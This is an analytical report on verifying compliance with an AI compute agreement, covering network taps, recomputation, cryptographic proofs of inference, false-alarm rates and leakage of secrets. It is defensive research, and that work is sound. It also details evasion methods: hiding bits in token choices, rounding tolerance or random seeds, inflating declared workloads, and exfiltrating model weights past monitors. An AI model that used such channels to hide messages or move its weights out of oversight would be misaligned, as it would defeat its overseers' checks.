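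Some of the parts already exist. Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic on its exchange network in Frankfurt, and researchers at Rice University built a switch that removes hidden messages from packet headers and timing. But nobody has built the hard-wired version of that switch that a treaty would probably require. Amodo is still studying whether simple optical splitters work on the fastest links under realistic conditions.

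#### Honest answers, inflated workloads

If one declared job in a thousand is false and a rerun always exposes a false one, 3,000 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the host can hide a training run without falsifying any answers. It can answer every customer honestly and exaggerate how much computation the answers took. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this:

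- The host claims to have run the same job more often than it did.
- It submits code with useless calculations and skips them.
- It declares inference whose answers it can predict with less computation than running the model would take.

They think the second would be the hardest for the verifier to handle. A trial should seed all three, because a rerun could confirm the answer without exposing any of them.

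Cankaya also suggests comparing the declared jobs with what the chips could have done in the time. Optionally, the verifier could fill a pod's memory with random data and ask for random pieces of it under a tight deadline. If the host has secretly kept something else in memory, some of the random data will be missing or slow to arrive. Filling the working memory would take tens of minutes and filling the disks hours, so a trial should record the downtime. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

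### How much could leave unexplained?

A host gains little from a secret model if nothing useful can leave the cluster. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a proposal for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, builds on this idea. All traffic passes through a checkpoint that records commitments to the encrypted data. The verifier occasionally picks an output at random, and the host has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well, because a better prediction leaves less room for a hidden message.

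Information theory gives a way to measure that room. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A token that the rerun predicts with certainty can't carry a hidden message, but if two tokens are equally likely, the host can hide one bit in its choice between them. In general, a token to which the rerun gives probability q leaves −log₂ q bits unexplained. The unexplained bandwidth is the total number of unexplained bits in the output sent each second.

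Measuring a leak in bits per second is more informative than a yes or no because the parties can work out what a host could do with it. Peigné and colleagues put the weights of a model with 405 billion parameters at about 810 GB. Moving them out would take 1.8 hours at one gigabit a second, 75 days at one megabit a second, and 205 years at one kilobit a second. But one kilobit a second is enough for about 60 tokens of text a second, at 16 bits each, so the host could still use a secret model without moving it out of the building. The parties would have to decide whether that kind of use matters.

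The same unit shows how complete the taps' coverage has to be. Suppose the invented site sends out 100 gigabits a second and the taps miss 0.1% of that traffic. The missed traffic is 100 megabits a second, enough to move the 810 GB in 18 hours.

Signals can also escape without using the data cables, for example by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks reducing such leaks to below kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues specified would also remove signals hidden in the timing of packets.

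To test these methods, the organisers can give an opposing team a file of random data inside the cluster and measure how many bits per second a partner outside receives correctly. The result is a lower bound on how fast data can leak, since a better team might get more out. Recomputation gives an upper estimate, but only for the traffic it covers. The ICML proposal includes a plan for a prototype but no measured bandwidth, so even a crude result from one pod would be new.

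### Why honest runs disagree

Even when the host is honest, recomputation leaves some differences from the original results unexplained. Computers store most of the numbers in an AI model with few digits and round them constantly, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds the sum back to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the other 4. If it adds the fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

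GPUs split long sums into parts, and the order in which they combine the parts can change with the software, the timing and the number of requests the chip handles together. A different order can change the rounding, though usually by too little to affect the answer. But if two tokens are almost tied, rounding can decide which one the model picks, and, as Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable*, every later token can then change too. The verifier can keep one mismatch from affecting later comparisons by giving the model the text that the host actually sent and checking each token in turn.

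To set a tolerance, organisers can rerun honest jobs on every permitted type of chip and setting, record how often tokens differ, and choose a limit that few honest jobs exceed. A cheat can still avoid detection by keeping any differences within that limit.

Suppose the invented site sends out 10 million tokens a second. The host may swap any token for one alternative as long as the share of swapped tokens, p, stays within the limit. Suppose also that its partner outside can work out which tokens it swapped. The pattern of swaps can then carry up to −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits per token.

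| Share of tokens that may differ | Hidden bits per token | Hidden bits per second | Days to send 810 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 114,000 | 657 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 808,000 | 93 |
| 10% | 0.469 | 4.7 million | 16 |

A better rule would accept a different token only where the rerun shows a near tie. If 1% of tokens are near ties between two candidates, the host can send one bit with each by choosing between them, or 100,000 bits a second. Sending the 810 GB would then take 750 days instead of 93, even though 1% of tokens could still differ.

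#### Making the rerun exact

A check that needed no tolerance would be better. Cankaya argues this is possible if the host avoids operations whose order depends on chance and records the type of chip, the exact weights, the software, how it split the model across chips, and how many requests it processed together. A computer of a different type can then imitate the original rounding. He has demonstrated this for Qwen3 4B, a small language model, with a program he has not yet optimised for speed.

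Peigné and colleagues report that forcing the chips to add in a fixed order slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6–8.2%. Fixing the order is harder when a host splits single layers of a model across several chips. The settings for that case reduce communication speed by 64–89%, and the proposed remedy is custom software that hasn't been written yet. A trial should therefore include a model too large for one chip.

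An exact match can still hide a message. Chatbots usually choose tokens partly at random, starting from a number called a seed. If the host can pick any of 1,024 seeds, it can send ten bits per reply, and the rerun will still match exactly because it uses the same seed. At 100,000 replies a second, that is a megabit a second. To prevent this, the host must not control the seed. Cankaya and colleagues make the random choices in their gateway with coin-flip protocols, in which both sides contribute to a random number. An opposing team should try to send data through the seeds as well as through the tolerance.

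### Proof instead of a rerun

A zero-knowledge proof could let the host show that a stated computation produced a result without revealing the private data behind it. The verifier's computers would not have to handle the host's secrets, so Cankaya sees proofs as a possible replacement for the sealed room. The main obstacle has been the amount of computation the proofs require.

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released a prototype called FlashProve. The host publishes a commitment to a model's weights once, then produces a proof for each reply, which anyone can check against the commitment. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives these results:

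- The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 MB.
- Checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one.
- One H100 proves about 110 tokens a second.
- Preparing the model takes about 39 minutes and then covers roughly 16 million requests.

Producing FlashProve's proofs took about 70 to 95 times the GPU time of ordinary prompt processing, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. But an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve would need about nine seconds.

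A 95-fold overhead rules out proving every reply, but the verifier only needs a sample. If the host proves one reply in 100,000, the extra computation is about 0.1%. Cankaya calculated that 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day with zkLLM, an older system that needs 803 seconds per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model. If none of those proofs failed, the verifier could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.028% of that day's replies were false. At FlashProve's reported speed, one H100 could produce about 9,300 proofs a day.

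#### What a valid proof covers

By default, a FlashProve proof checks one token of a reply. An optional setting checks every token, but less strictly. The system handles at most 1,024 tokens, and it doesn't check random choices between tokens. Solberg, who built a competing system called Sable, adds that if the host cuts a reply short, it still passes as a complete, shorter reply.

FlashProve also proves a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, which avoids the rounding problem. Solberg writes that this version's top choice of token differed from the ordinary model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If 6.8% of tokens differ independently, a 100-token reply from the ordinary model would match the whole-number version at every position about once in 1,100 tries. Ticong reports that none of the 192 ordinary replies in Anthropic's test matched at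 every position. An honest host would have to serve the whole-number model to all its customers, or the verifier would have to loosen the check to allow some mismatches.

A trial should therefore measure how much worse or slower the provable model is than the original, and what resources the proofs require. Sable gives some idea of the loss in quality. Its whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on a test of general knowledge and within 1.7 points on school mathematics.

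A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including random choices and where the reply stops. Producing one takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens in Solberg's own software. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so a verifier requesting 1,000 a day would have the weights in under three weeks. He intends the current version for models whose weights are already public.

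#### Testing a proof that should never fail

In theory, a cheat has almost no chance of fooling such a system. Solberg calculates an error probability of 2^−103 for the interactive version of his proof. No trial could confirm a number that small by counting failures, and a cheat is far more likely to succeed by exploiting mistakes in the software. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic does not promise that its paper, its formally checked protocol and its running code all match. Organisers should pay an opposing team to try to forge a proof, and run damaged proofs through both of FlashProve's checking programs to see whether they ever disagree.

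Some methods use less computing but accept a larger risk of error by design. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the host commits to a record of the whole computation and reveals only randomly chosen parts. In tests on an image model and a 7-billion-parameter language model, this cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds. A trial would need to measure how often the random checks miss a small change to the computation.

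### How far have proofs of training come?

Proofs of training are much less advanced. Peigné and colleagues cite VeriLoRA, which proves one step of light training on a 13-billion-parameter model in about 250 seconds on one A100. A frontier run takes millions of steps, uses a much larger model and changes all its weights. Baker and colleagues report an estimate that proving full training would multiply its cost by about 500,000.

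Peigné and colleagues hope to avoid most of that by proving only randomly chosen steps. Before the run, the host commits to its data, starting weights and model design. During the run, it publishes hashes of intermediate results while taps record the traffic between servers. When the verifier picks a step, the host reruns it and proves that the result agrees with the earlier commitments. The proof checks the ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so the host would not have to train a model that uses whole-number arithmetic.

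They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training, excluding the proofs, and that a deployable proof of concept would take about three years. The estimate for fixed-order arithmetic comes from the test on eight H100s, but the complete system has only been designed, not built. The hashing currently adds 1.6–3.3%, which they expect to reduce to 0.5–1.5%.

The first version would also leave out reinforcement learning, training across several data centers, and mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only part of the model. FlashProve works only on mixture-of-experts models, so a trial couldn't yet use both systems on the same model. Other groups are trying to prove narrower claims. The summary of the *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions University of Birmingham research on proving properties such as the amount of computation used in training.

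Even a perfect proof of the declared run would not show what the host's other chips were doing, so the verifier would still need the taps or some other check on the rest of the site.

### What to measure for each method

| Quantity | Network taps | Recomputation | Cryptographic proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a false claim passes | Share of secret transfers that leave no mismatch in the record | Share of seeded false jobs that a rerun accepts | Forged proofs accepted, with the team's time and budget |
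| Coverage | Share of all bytes sent that the taps recorded | Share of recorded bytes that a rerun can reproduce | Share of real jobs that the system can prove |
| Unexplained bandwidth | Bits per second through missed cables, radio, power lines and timing | Bits per second through the tolerance and the seeds | Bits per second through anything the proof leaves out |
| Overhead | Equipment, and any slowing of the network | Slower computation from fixed-order settings, and GPU time for reruns | GPU time per proof, and the speed and quality lost by a provable model |
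| Honest runs rejected | Honest traffic with missing or wrong hashes | Honest jobs outside the tolerance | Honest jobs without a valid proof |

The organisers should measure all five with the same settings, because a stricter tolerance leaves less unexplained bandwidth but rejects more honest runs. If they tested the opposing team under a strict setting and the honest jobs under a loose one, both results would look good even though no single system had achieved both.

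## How many false alarms could an agreement bear?

An agreement could bear many false alarms if software cleared them within minutes, but very few wrongful accusations. The tolerable number depends on what happens after an alarm. It also depends on how many violations the verifier is willing to miss, because most ways of reducing false alarms also reduce the chance of detecting violations.

### The detection curve

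Most detectors give each reading a score, and the verifier chooses the score above which a reading counts as suspicious. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed violations. A detection curve shows this trade-off by plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives the probability that a chip is training, so its user can change the threshold without refitting the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms than a cloud company that doesn't want to trouble its customers.

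The published result is one point on the curve, with 98.9% detection and 3.06% false alarms. The table estimates the rest of the curve by assuming that the scores of honest and training readings follow two bell curves of equal width. It uses the same assumption to estimate the curve for a disguise that the classifier detects 43% of the time at the same threshold. The real curves may have a different shape, especially in the last rows.

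| False-alarm rate per reading | Undisguised training detected | Disguised training detected | False flags a day at the invented site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 66% | 28.8 million |
| 3.06% | 98.9% | 43% | 8.8 million |
| 1% | 97% | 26% | 2.9 million |
| 0.1% | 86% | 8% | 288,000 |
| 0.0001% | 28% | 0.1% | 288 |

Lowering the false-alarm rate from 3.06% to 0.1% reduces detection of undisguised training by 13 percentage points, but it leaves little chance of detecting training that uses the disguise. A trial that plotted detection against false alarms only for undisguised training would greatly understate how much detection is lost with a strict threshold.

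A low false-alarm rate means little without the detection rate at the same threshold. In one of Kimpson's faulty set-ups, the recordings used to set the threshold included an idle chip, which the monitor had not learned to accept. The resulting threshold was so high that the monitor raised no false alarms on the test day and missed all 188 episodes of hidden training. The working version had raised one false alarm, so anyone comparing only false alarms would have chosen the version that missed every episode.

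### Three per cent of what?

The 3.06% false-alarm rate applies to half-minute readings from single chips. There are 2,880 half-minutes in a day, so a compliant site with 100,000 accelerators would produce 288 million readings and about 8.8 million false flags a day. If an analyst needed ten minutes to check each one, the verifier would need about 184,000 analysts.

A false-alarm rate of 3.06% per chip per year would give the site about eight false alarms a day. The same rate per site per year would give it about one every 33 years.

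Kimpson's 8.8 hours of permitted work were too few to establish rates this low, and the chip was busy for only about half an hour of them. The monitor raised no alarm during that half-hour of declared inference, which gives a 95% upper bound of 6.3 alarms an hour. At that rate, 100,000 busy chips would produce 15 million alarms a day.

Suppose the verifier could handle ten alarms a day from the whole site, or one for every 10,000 days that a chip runs. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher, a trial would need about 30,000 chip-days without a false alarm, for example 1,000 chips for a month. Even this assumes that the chips err independently.

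### Adding up the readings

The verifier doesn't have to respond to every flag, because a run of 10^26 FLOP occupies many chips for a long time. For example, it would occupy a tenth of the invented site's chips for 289 days.

If errors were independent, adding up each chip's readings over a day would solve most of the problem. A compliant chip would get about 88 false flags a day and would almost never get more than 200. A chip training under the 43% disguise would get about 1,240. The verifier could ignore every chip with fewer than 200 flags and still find the disguised training on the first day.

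Errors are unlikely to be independent, though. An average of 3.06% could mean that the detector wrongly flags every honest chip about 3% of the time, or that about 3% of honest chips run a program it always mistakes for training. In the second case, 3,060 chips at the site would seem to be training constantly, and more readings would only make the verifier more confident in the mistake. This is plausible because one classifier that Kimpson tested flagged every window of permitted prompt-reading.

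False alarms can also happen at the same time. In five recordings of declared inference, Kimpson's monitor flagged five of 850 windows, the first window of each recording. If a host restarted a service on 20,000 chips after a software update, many of them might raise a flag together. This could falsely trigger a rule that detects the start of a training run by looking for many suspicious chips at once.

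Even a weak correlation does a lot of damage. If the errors of any two readings have a correlation of r, then averaging n readings is only as informative as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.01 between readings, a chip's 2,880 daily readings are equivalent to about 97 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 100. The rule that ignores chips with fewer than 200 flags would then pick out more than 1,000 honest chips a day.

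Another way to combine chips is to measure the whole site's power. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated using a meter to detect the roughly once-a-second rhythm of a large training run. They set it to give false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows, or about three a day for one meter. It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs. The disguise that was hardest to detect varied the amount of work in each training step and hid the run in up to 73% of windows. Over a whole day, the method still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run.

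That is a large improvement, but if the misses had been independent, a day of 288 windows should have caught nearly every run. Some runs probably stayed hard to detect all day. Kimpson and colleagues also warn that the meter detects a rhythm, so other programs with a similar rhythm set it off too. Watching such a program for longer doesn't make it look any less like training. Because they simulated both the training and the honest work, their false-alarm rate still needs testing at a real site.

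A trial should therefore record the chip, program and time of each false flag. It should also change the honest work often, because running the same program on 1,000 chips for a month may amount to a single test of that program.

### When most accusations are wrong

Suppose the verifier combines all its evidence into one verdict per site per year, with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. If 10 of 1,000 sites cheat, the verifier accuses nine of them and about 50 of the 990 honest sites, so only about 15% of its accusations are right.

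| Share of sites that cheat | Share of accusations that are right |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 50% | 95% |

Nobody knows what share of sites would really be cheating, and rivals will disagree about it. A government that thinks half of the other side's sites are cheating would treat an alarm as near proof, while one that thinks one in 1,000 is cheating would expect the alarm to be a mistake. A trial can't settle this, because its organisers decide how many violations to stage. If they made half of the cases violations, 95% of the inspectors' accusations would be right, but that figure couldn't be used to predict how many would be right under a real agreement.

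If a second check had the same error rates and were independent of the first, it would raise the share of accusations that are correct from 15% to 77%. Detection would fall from 90% to 81%, because both checks would have to flag a violation. But if a program set off the first alarm by resembling training, repeating the measurement would probably repeat the error. The second check should use different evidence, such as a rerun of the declared job.

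A 15% chance of cheating is too low for an accusation but plenty for a question. If p is the chance that the host is cheating, M is the harm of failing to act against a cheat, and F is the harm of acting against an honest host, the verifier should act when pM is greater than (1 − p)F. That means acting when

p > F / (F + M)

If a wrongful accusation does as much harm as a missed violation, the verifier should accuse only when cheating is more likely than not. If an unnecessary question does a hundredth as much harm, the verifier should ask as soon as the chance of cheating passes about 1%.

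### From a flag to an accusation

This reasoning favours a series of responses, each needing stronger evidence than the last:

1. In an automatic recheck, software looks for a faulty sensor and compares the flag with other signals.
2. In a request for clarification, the verifier asks the host what the chips were doing and for evidence it can check.
3. During a visit, inspectors examine the chips and records themselves.
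4. With a formal accusation, the verifier tells the other parties that it believes the host broke the agreement.

Nuclear inspectors also escalate in steps, looking for an innocent cause before they treat a discrepancy as a possible anomaly. The IAEA usually has 60 days after an inspection to tell the state about any discrepancies and whether it has resolved them.

Kimpson also recommends treating an alarm from his monitor as a reason to investigate. The monitor flagged a run that did all the calculations of training and then discarded every update. The calculations it detected were real, but only an investigation could have shown that the run trained no model.

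American rules for plants that handle weapons-usable nuclear material specify when an operator may close an alarm. *Alarm resolution*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the operator to find the cause within an approved time. The operator may close the case if a clerical or arithmetical error was clearly to blame, if it finds another specific cause, or if it can substantiate that no material is missing. Otherwise it must normally telephone the regulator within 24 hours. If more than five kilograms, by a weighted count, seem to have disappeared at once, it must generally stop the related processing until it has finished investigating.

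An AI agreement could copy the deadlines and the stronger response to larger apparent losses. But it couldn't leave the investigation to the operator, because a cheating host would make up an innocent explanation. A trial should check whether the verifier could have confirmed each explanation for itself.

The table uses invented numbers to show how the organisers might report a year's results from one site, where all 20 seeded violations set off an alarm.

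| Stage | Honest cases | Honest cases cleared | Median time to clear | Violations wrongly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic recheck | 1,000 | 950 | 10 minutes | 1 of 20 |
| Clarification | 50 | 44 | 12 days | 2 of 19 |
| Visit | 6 | 4 | 25 days | 0 of 17 |

Two honest cases and 17 violations remain open after the visits. The number of false alarms is 1,000, 50, 6 or 2, depending on the stage at which they are counted. Detection has fallen to 85%, because the checks that cleared honest cases also cleared three violations.

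### A tremor in the Kara Sea

A small seismic event near Russia's Arctic nuclear test site in 1997 shows what can happen when a government complains before it investigates. Russia had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty the year before. On 16 August, a prototype of the treaty's data centre detected the event and located it automatically within about an hour (Richards and Kim, 1997, *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*). The nearest station in the treaty's network was out of operation.

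Two days later a classified CIA alert told policymakers that Russia had probably tested a nuclear weapon. *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997) describes how the State Department then summoned the Russian ambassador and complained strongly. On 27 August the US government said publicly that the event had "explosive characteristics". According to the Arms Control Association, Russia's atomic energy minister replied that it was an ordinary earthquake, but his denial could hardly settle the matter.

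The main evidence against a nuclear test was the event's location. Norwegian seismologists quickly confirmed that it had happened under the Kara Sea, at least 100 km from the test site (Ringdal et al., 1997). Richards and Kim then compared records of the event from a station in Finland with the same station's records of a Soviet nuclear test at the site. Earthquakes and explosions both send out fast P waves and slower S waves, and the gap between their arrivals grows with distance. The gap was about eight seconds longer than for the Soviet test, so the event could not have happened at the test site. The P waves were also weak compared with the S waves, which is typical of an earthquake, and an aftershock followed four hours later.

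American officials were still calling the event "unresolved" in late September. They dropped the claim only in early November, about 80 days after the event, after four outside experts had reviewed the evidence. The experts concluded that the event was almost certainly not nuclear, but that the seismic data could not show for certain whether it was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion. They also agreed with the CIA that Russia had carried out weapons-related experiments at the site that month, which may help explain why analysts suspected a test so readily.

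The CIA defended its speed by saying that policymakers expect a rapid first judgement. That is fair, but a rapid judgement could have led to a question instead of a complaint. The instruments and seismologists took days, and the government took eleven weeks.

### Cases that stay open

The experts never fully identified the event, but they answered the question that mattered for the treaty. An AI trial should likewise let inspectors report "inconclusive" and ask them whether they are unsure of the signal's cause or of the host's compliance.

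The organisers also need a rule for counting undecided cases. Suppose a trial has 100 seeded violations and 100 honest cases. Inspectors report 70 of the violations, clear 10 and leave 20 undecided. They wrongly report 3 of the honest cases, clear 80 and leave 17 undecided.

| Treatment of undecided cases | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as cleared | 70% | 3% |
| Left out | 88% | 4% |
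| Counted as suspicious | 90% | 20% |

Someone could advertise 90% detection and 3% false alarms by taking each number from a different row. Publishing all six counts is safer.

If an agreement treats undecided cases as innocent, a cheating host only has to create enough confusion to prevent a decision. The IAEA guards against this by listing an inability to reach a safeguards objective, whatever the reason, as a possible anomaly. But an honest host may then face more inspections because a sensor broke.

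### Tired inspectors and noisy hosts

Frequent false alarms can also lower the detection rate. Inspectors who have cleared 1,000 alarms in a row will probably look less carefully at the next one, and their superiors may raise the alarm threshold to reduce the workload.

A host could restart services, install unusual but permitted programs and let sensors fail until the verifier got used to the alarms, and then begin a hidden training run. If a site normally has 20 alarms a day, chance alone would make the number vary between about 11 and 29, so five extra a day from the hidden run would not stand out. Over a month they would add 150 to an expected 600, which should be obvious if the normal rate is steady, so the host has a reason to keep it unsteady.

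A trial's organisers should let the opposing team cause false alarms on purpose. They should also spread similar violations over the whole trial and compare detection rates in the first and last weeks. Inspectors who catch nine in ten violations at the start may catch far fewer after two months of false alarms. As a possible remedy, the organisers could test a limit on unexplained alarms, above which the host must accept a visit.

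## How can leakage of sensitive information be measured?

Leakage is the sensitive information that the verifier gains beyond the answer to the compliance question. Every visit and request for clarification gives the inspectors another chance to learn such information. Organisers can calculate the most information that could leave a site, but that number doesn't show whether any of it is sensitive. To find out, they have to give skilled analysts the inspectors' data and see what the analysts can work out.

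### What the host wants to protect

A host has at least five kinds of secrets:

- Model weights are the finished product, and anyone who copies them gets the model without paying to train it.
- Training methods include the model's design, the choice of data and the fixes for runs that go wrong.
- Customer data include the questions people ask a chatbot, its answers and any files they upload.
- The site's capacity and reliability indicate how much computing a state could call on in a crisis.
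- National security work may share the building with commercial work, and even its presence there may be secret.

Inspectors could learn a lot about a host's capacity and national security work without copying any files. To check a compute threshold, they may need to know how many chips a site has, how the host connects them and how busy they are. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that these facts also show where a country's bottlenecks are and which facilities do military or intelligence work. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centers away from sensitive military sites, although that doesn't help where the two already share a site.

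Fear of leakage can also obstruct an agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes how the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it was worried about trade secrets. Disagreements between governments about biodefence and export controls were also obstacles.

### How many bits could get out?

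The simplest measure is the maximum number of bits that can leave through the verification channel. If a device can send the verifier one kilobyte a second, leaking a terabyte of model weights would take about 32 years. The host can enforce a limit like this without knowing what the verifier is trying to steal.

But a sentence explaining how to rescue a failing training run might take up 200 bytes, which would leak in a fifth of a second. The number of bits leaked is therefore a poor measure of their value.

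Research on theft through chatbot replies shows the same problem. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, estimate that checking replies could increase the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. By then, the model may be outdated. However, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) found that some attacks sending a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for 250 replies. At 0.03 bits per token, a 128-bit encryption key would fit in about 4,300 tokens, or a few long replies.

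In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), a small language model asked a stronger one ten yes/no questions about each problem it had got wrong, so it received ten bits per problem. On the easier tests, it then solved 23–72% of the problems it had missed and the stronger model could solve, but it solved 19–67% when it answered its own questions. The stronger model's answers added at most about nine percentage points on any test, so most of the improvement came from giving the small model another try.

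The game of Twenty Questions, which the same paper uses as its starting point, provides better evidence. Twenty well-chosen yes/no answers can pick out one item from about a million. An inspector who can choose the questions needs only ten such answers to identify which of 1,024 training recipes a host is using.

A limit on bits is most useful when the verifier receives only short answers. One yes/no verdict a day can't carry more than 365 bits a year. For a raw recording, the limit is usually too high to be of much use. Suppose a probe takes ten million power readings a second and stores each as a 12-bit number. In principle, the recording could carry a terabyte of information in less than 19 hours, but it is very unlikely to contain a copy of the weights.

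### How much better can an analyst guess?

Mutual information measures how much the data reduce uncertainty about a particular secret. If S is the secret and D is the data the inspectors took away, the leakage in bits is

I(S; D) = H(S) − H(S | D)

H(S) is the uncertainty about the secret before anyone sees the data, and H(S | D) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose a host uses one of 16 equally likely training methods, so the uncertainty starts at four bits. If a power recording narrows the choice to four equally likely methods, two bits of uncertainty remain, so the recording has leaked two bits.

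The same leak is easier to picture as a guessing advantage. An analyst would name the right method 6% of the time without the recording and 25% of the time with it, so the advantage is 19 percentage points.

Mutual information can hide rare, severe leaks because it is an average. Suppose a monitor reveals a 128-bit encryption key on one day in 1,000 and nothing on the other days. It leaks an average of 0.128 bits a day, about as much as a monitor that lets an analyst answer one new yes/no question a day correctly 71% of the time instead of 50%. A host would fear the first monitor much more, so organisers should report the worst case along with the average.

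Both measures also depend on what the analyst knew beforehand and how well the analyst uses the data. If a skilled analyst succeeds in extracting information from the data, at least that much leaked, but failure by a poor analyst is only weak evidence that little leaked.

### Hiding one customer among many

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a report would look almost the same with or without one particular record. Suppose two versions of a site's records differ only in whether one customer's job ran that day. A reporting method is ε-differentially private if, for every possible set of reports R,

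P(report in R | job ran) ≤ e^ε × P(report in R | job did not run)

and the same holds with the two cases swapped. The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about the job. At ε = 0.1, seeing the report can change the odds that the job ran by at most 11%.

The usual way to achieve this is to add random noise. Suppose a protected monitor at the invented site reports how many accelerators seem to be doing undeclared training, and a customer's job can change that number by up to 100. For ε = 0.1, the monitor would need to add noise of typically about 1,000 accelerators. A hidden run on 10,000 accelerators would still be easy to detect. With the alarm set at 5,000, noise alone would cause a false alarm or a miss only about once in 300 reports.

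Differential privacy can't protect a secret as large as the violation the verifier is looking for. If the report had to look almost the same with or without the hidden training run, the detection rate could be at most e^ε times the false-alarm rate. With ε = 1 and 1% false alarms, the verifier would detect fewer than 3% of hidden runs. Differential privacy can therefore hide a customer's job, but not a site's total capacity from a verifier who needs to know it.

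Repeated reports also weaken the protection. In the simplest accounting, the values of ε add up, so after 30 daily reports at ε = 0.1, the odds could change by a factor of 20. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but it still grows with each report. The parties need to agree on who adds the noise, because a host could use fake noise to hide a violation, and a verifier would see the true number before adding noise to it.

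### Trying to recover planted secrets

The most direct test is to plant secrets at the site, let the inspectors do their normal work, and then have a team of analysts try to recover the secrets from everything the inspectors took away. The analysts should have the inspectors' notes and recordings and be able to question the inspectors about what they remember.

| Kind of secret | What the organisers could plant | What counts as recovery |
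|---|---|---|
| Weights | Random numbers in one small layer of a model | The share of numbers the analysts get right |
| Training methods | One of 16 methods, chosen at random | The right method |
| Customer data | Invented conversations containing names and passwords | The exact text, or its meaning |
| Capacity and reliability | A breakdown affecting a random number of chips | The date and approximate size |
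| National security work | Dummy "military" jobs at random times | The servers and times |

A second team of analysts should make the same guesses without any of the inspectors' data. The small language model that answered its own questions is an example of why this comparison is needed. If the first team names the right training method in 30% of cases and the second team does so in 25% using only public information, the inspectors' data improved the guesses by only 5 percentage points.

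The organisers should also record what the inspectors collected, even if the analysts can't use it yet. *PrivacyPeek* (2026), which audits AI agents, separates collection from disclosure. In one of its examples, a customer-service agent only has to report someone's loyalty points and delivery status, but it also looks up purchases of prenatal vitamins and baby furniture. Those records don't mention a pregnancy, but anyone reading them would suspect one. An inspector's notebook can also let readers infer sensitive information that it doesn't state.

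The result is only a lower bound on leakage, and its usefulness depends on how closely the planted secrets resemble real ones. Random numbers in a small layer are a reasonable substitute for weights, but a real training method may leave traces that the organisers didn't think to imitate. If the test uses an openly available model and invented customers, the host can learn how much the inspectors can find out without risking real secrets.

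### What monitoring signals have already revealed

A side channel is a physical signal, such as a chip's power draw, that unintentionally reveals information about what the chip is doing. The meters proposed for detecting hidden training rely on side channels, and other researchers have used the same kinds of signals to steal secrets.

Power draw can reveal how a model is built. Maia, Xiao and colleagues used a $3 sensor on a graphics card's power cable to work out the order, type and width of a model's layers (*Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, 2022). They needed the signal from only one query, and they had to know the query's size but not its contents.

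Xiao, Feng and colleagues built ModelSpy, which uses a chip's radio emissions to reconstruct a model's design from up to six metres away, even through walls. It estimated the layers' settings with 94% accuracy. The tests used five high-end consumer chips, so they don't show how well this would work in a hall full of accelerators. But an inspector with a probe clamped to one accelerator's cable wouldn't have to pick out that accelerator's signal from across a room.

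Stealing weights is much harder. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) held a probe over a small Nvidia chip and recovered all 288 weights in one layer of a tiny model. A one-terabyte model, at two bytes per weight, has 500 billion weights. The attack also required control over some of the model's inputs, which an inspector with only a meter would lack. The risk is greater for a host that has lightly retrained an open model, because a thief would need only the small set of weights that changed.

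Their work also includes a screening test that a trial could use. The tester runs a model many times with one fixed secret value and many times with random ones, then checks whether the recordings differ statistically. If they do, the signal depends on the secret, even if nobody knows how to recover it. Horvath and colleagues used this test and found signs of leakage in radio signals from a language model running on a consumer chip.

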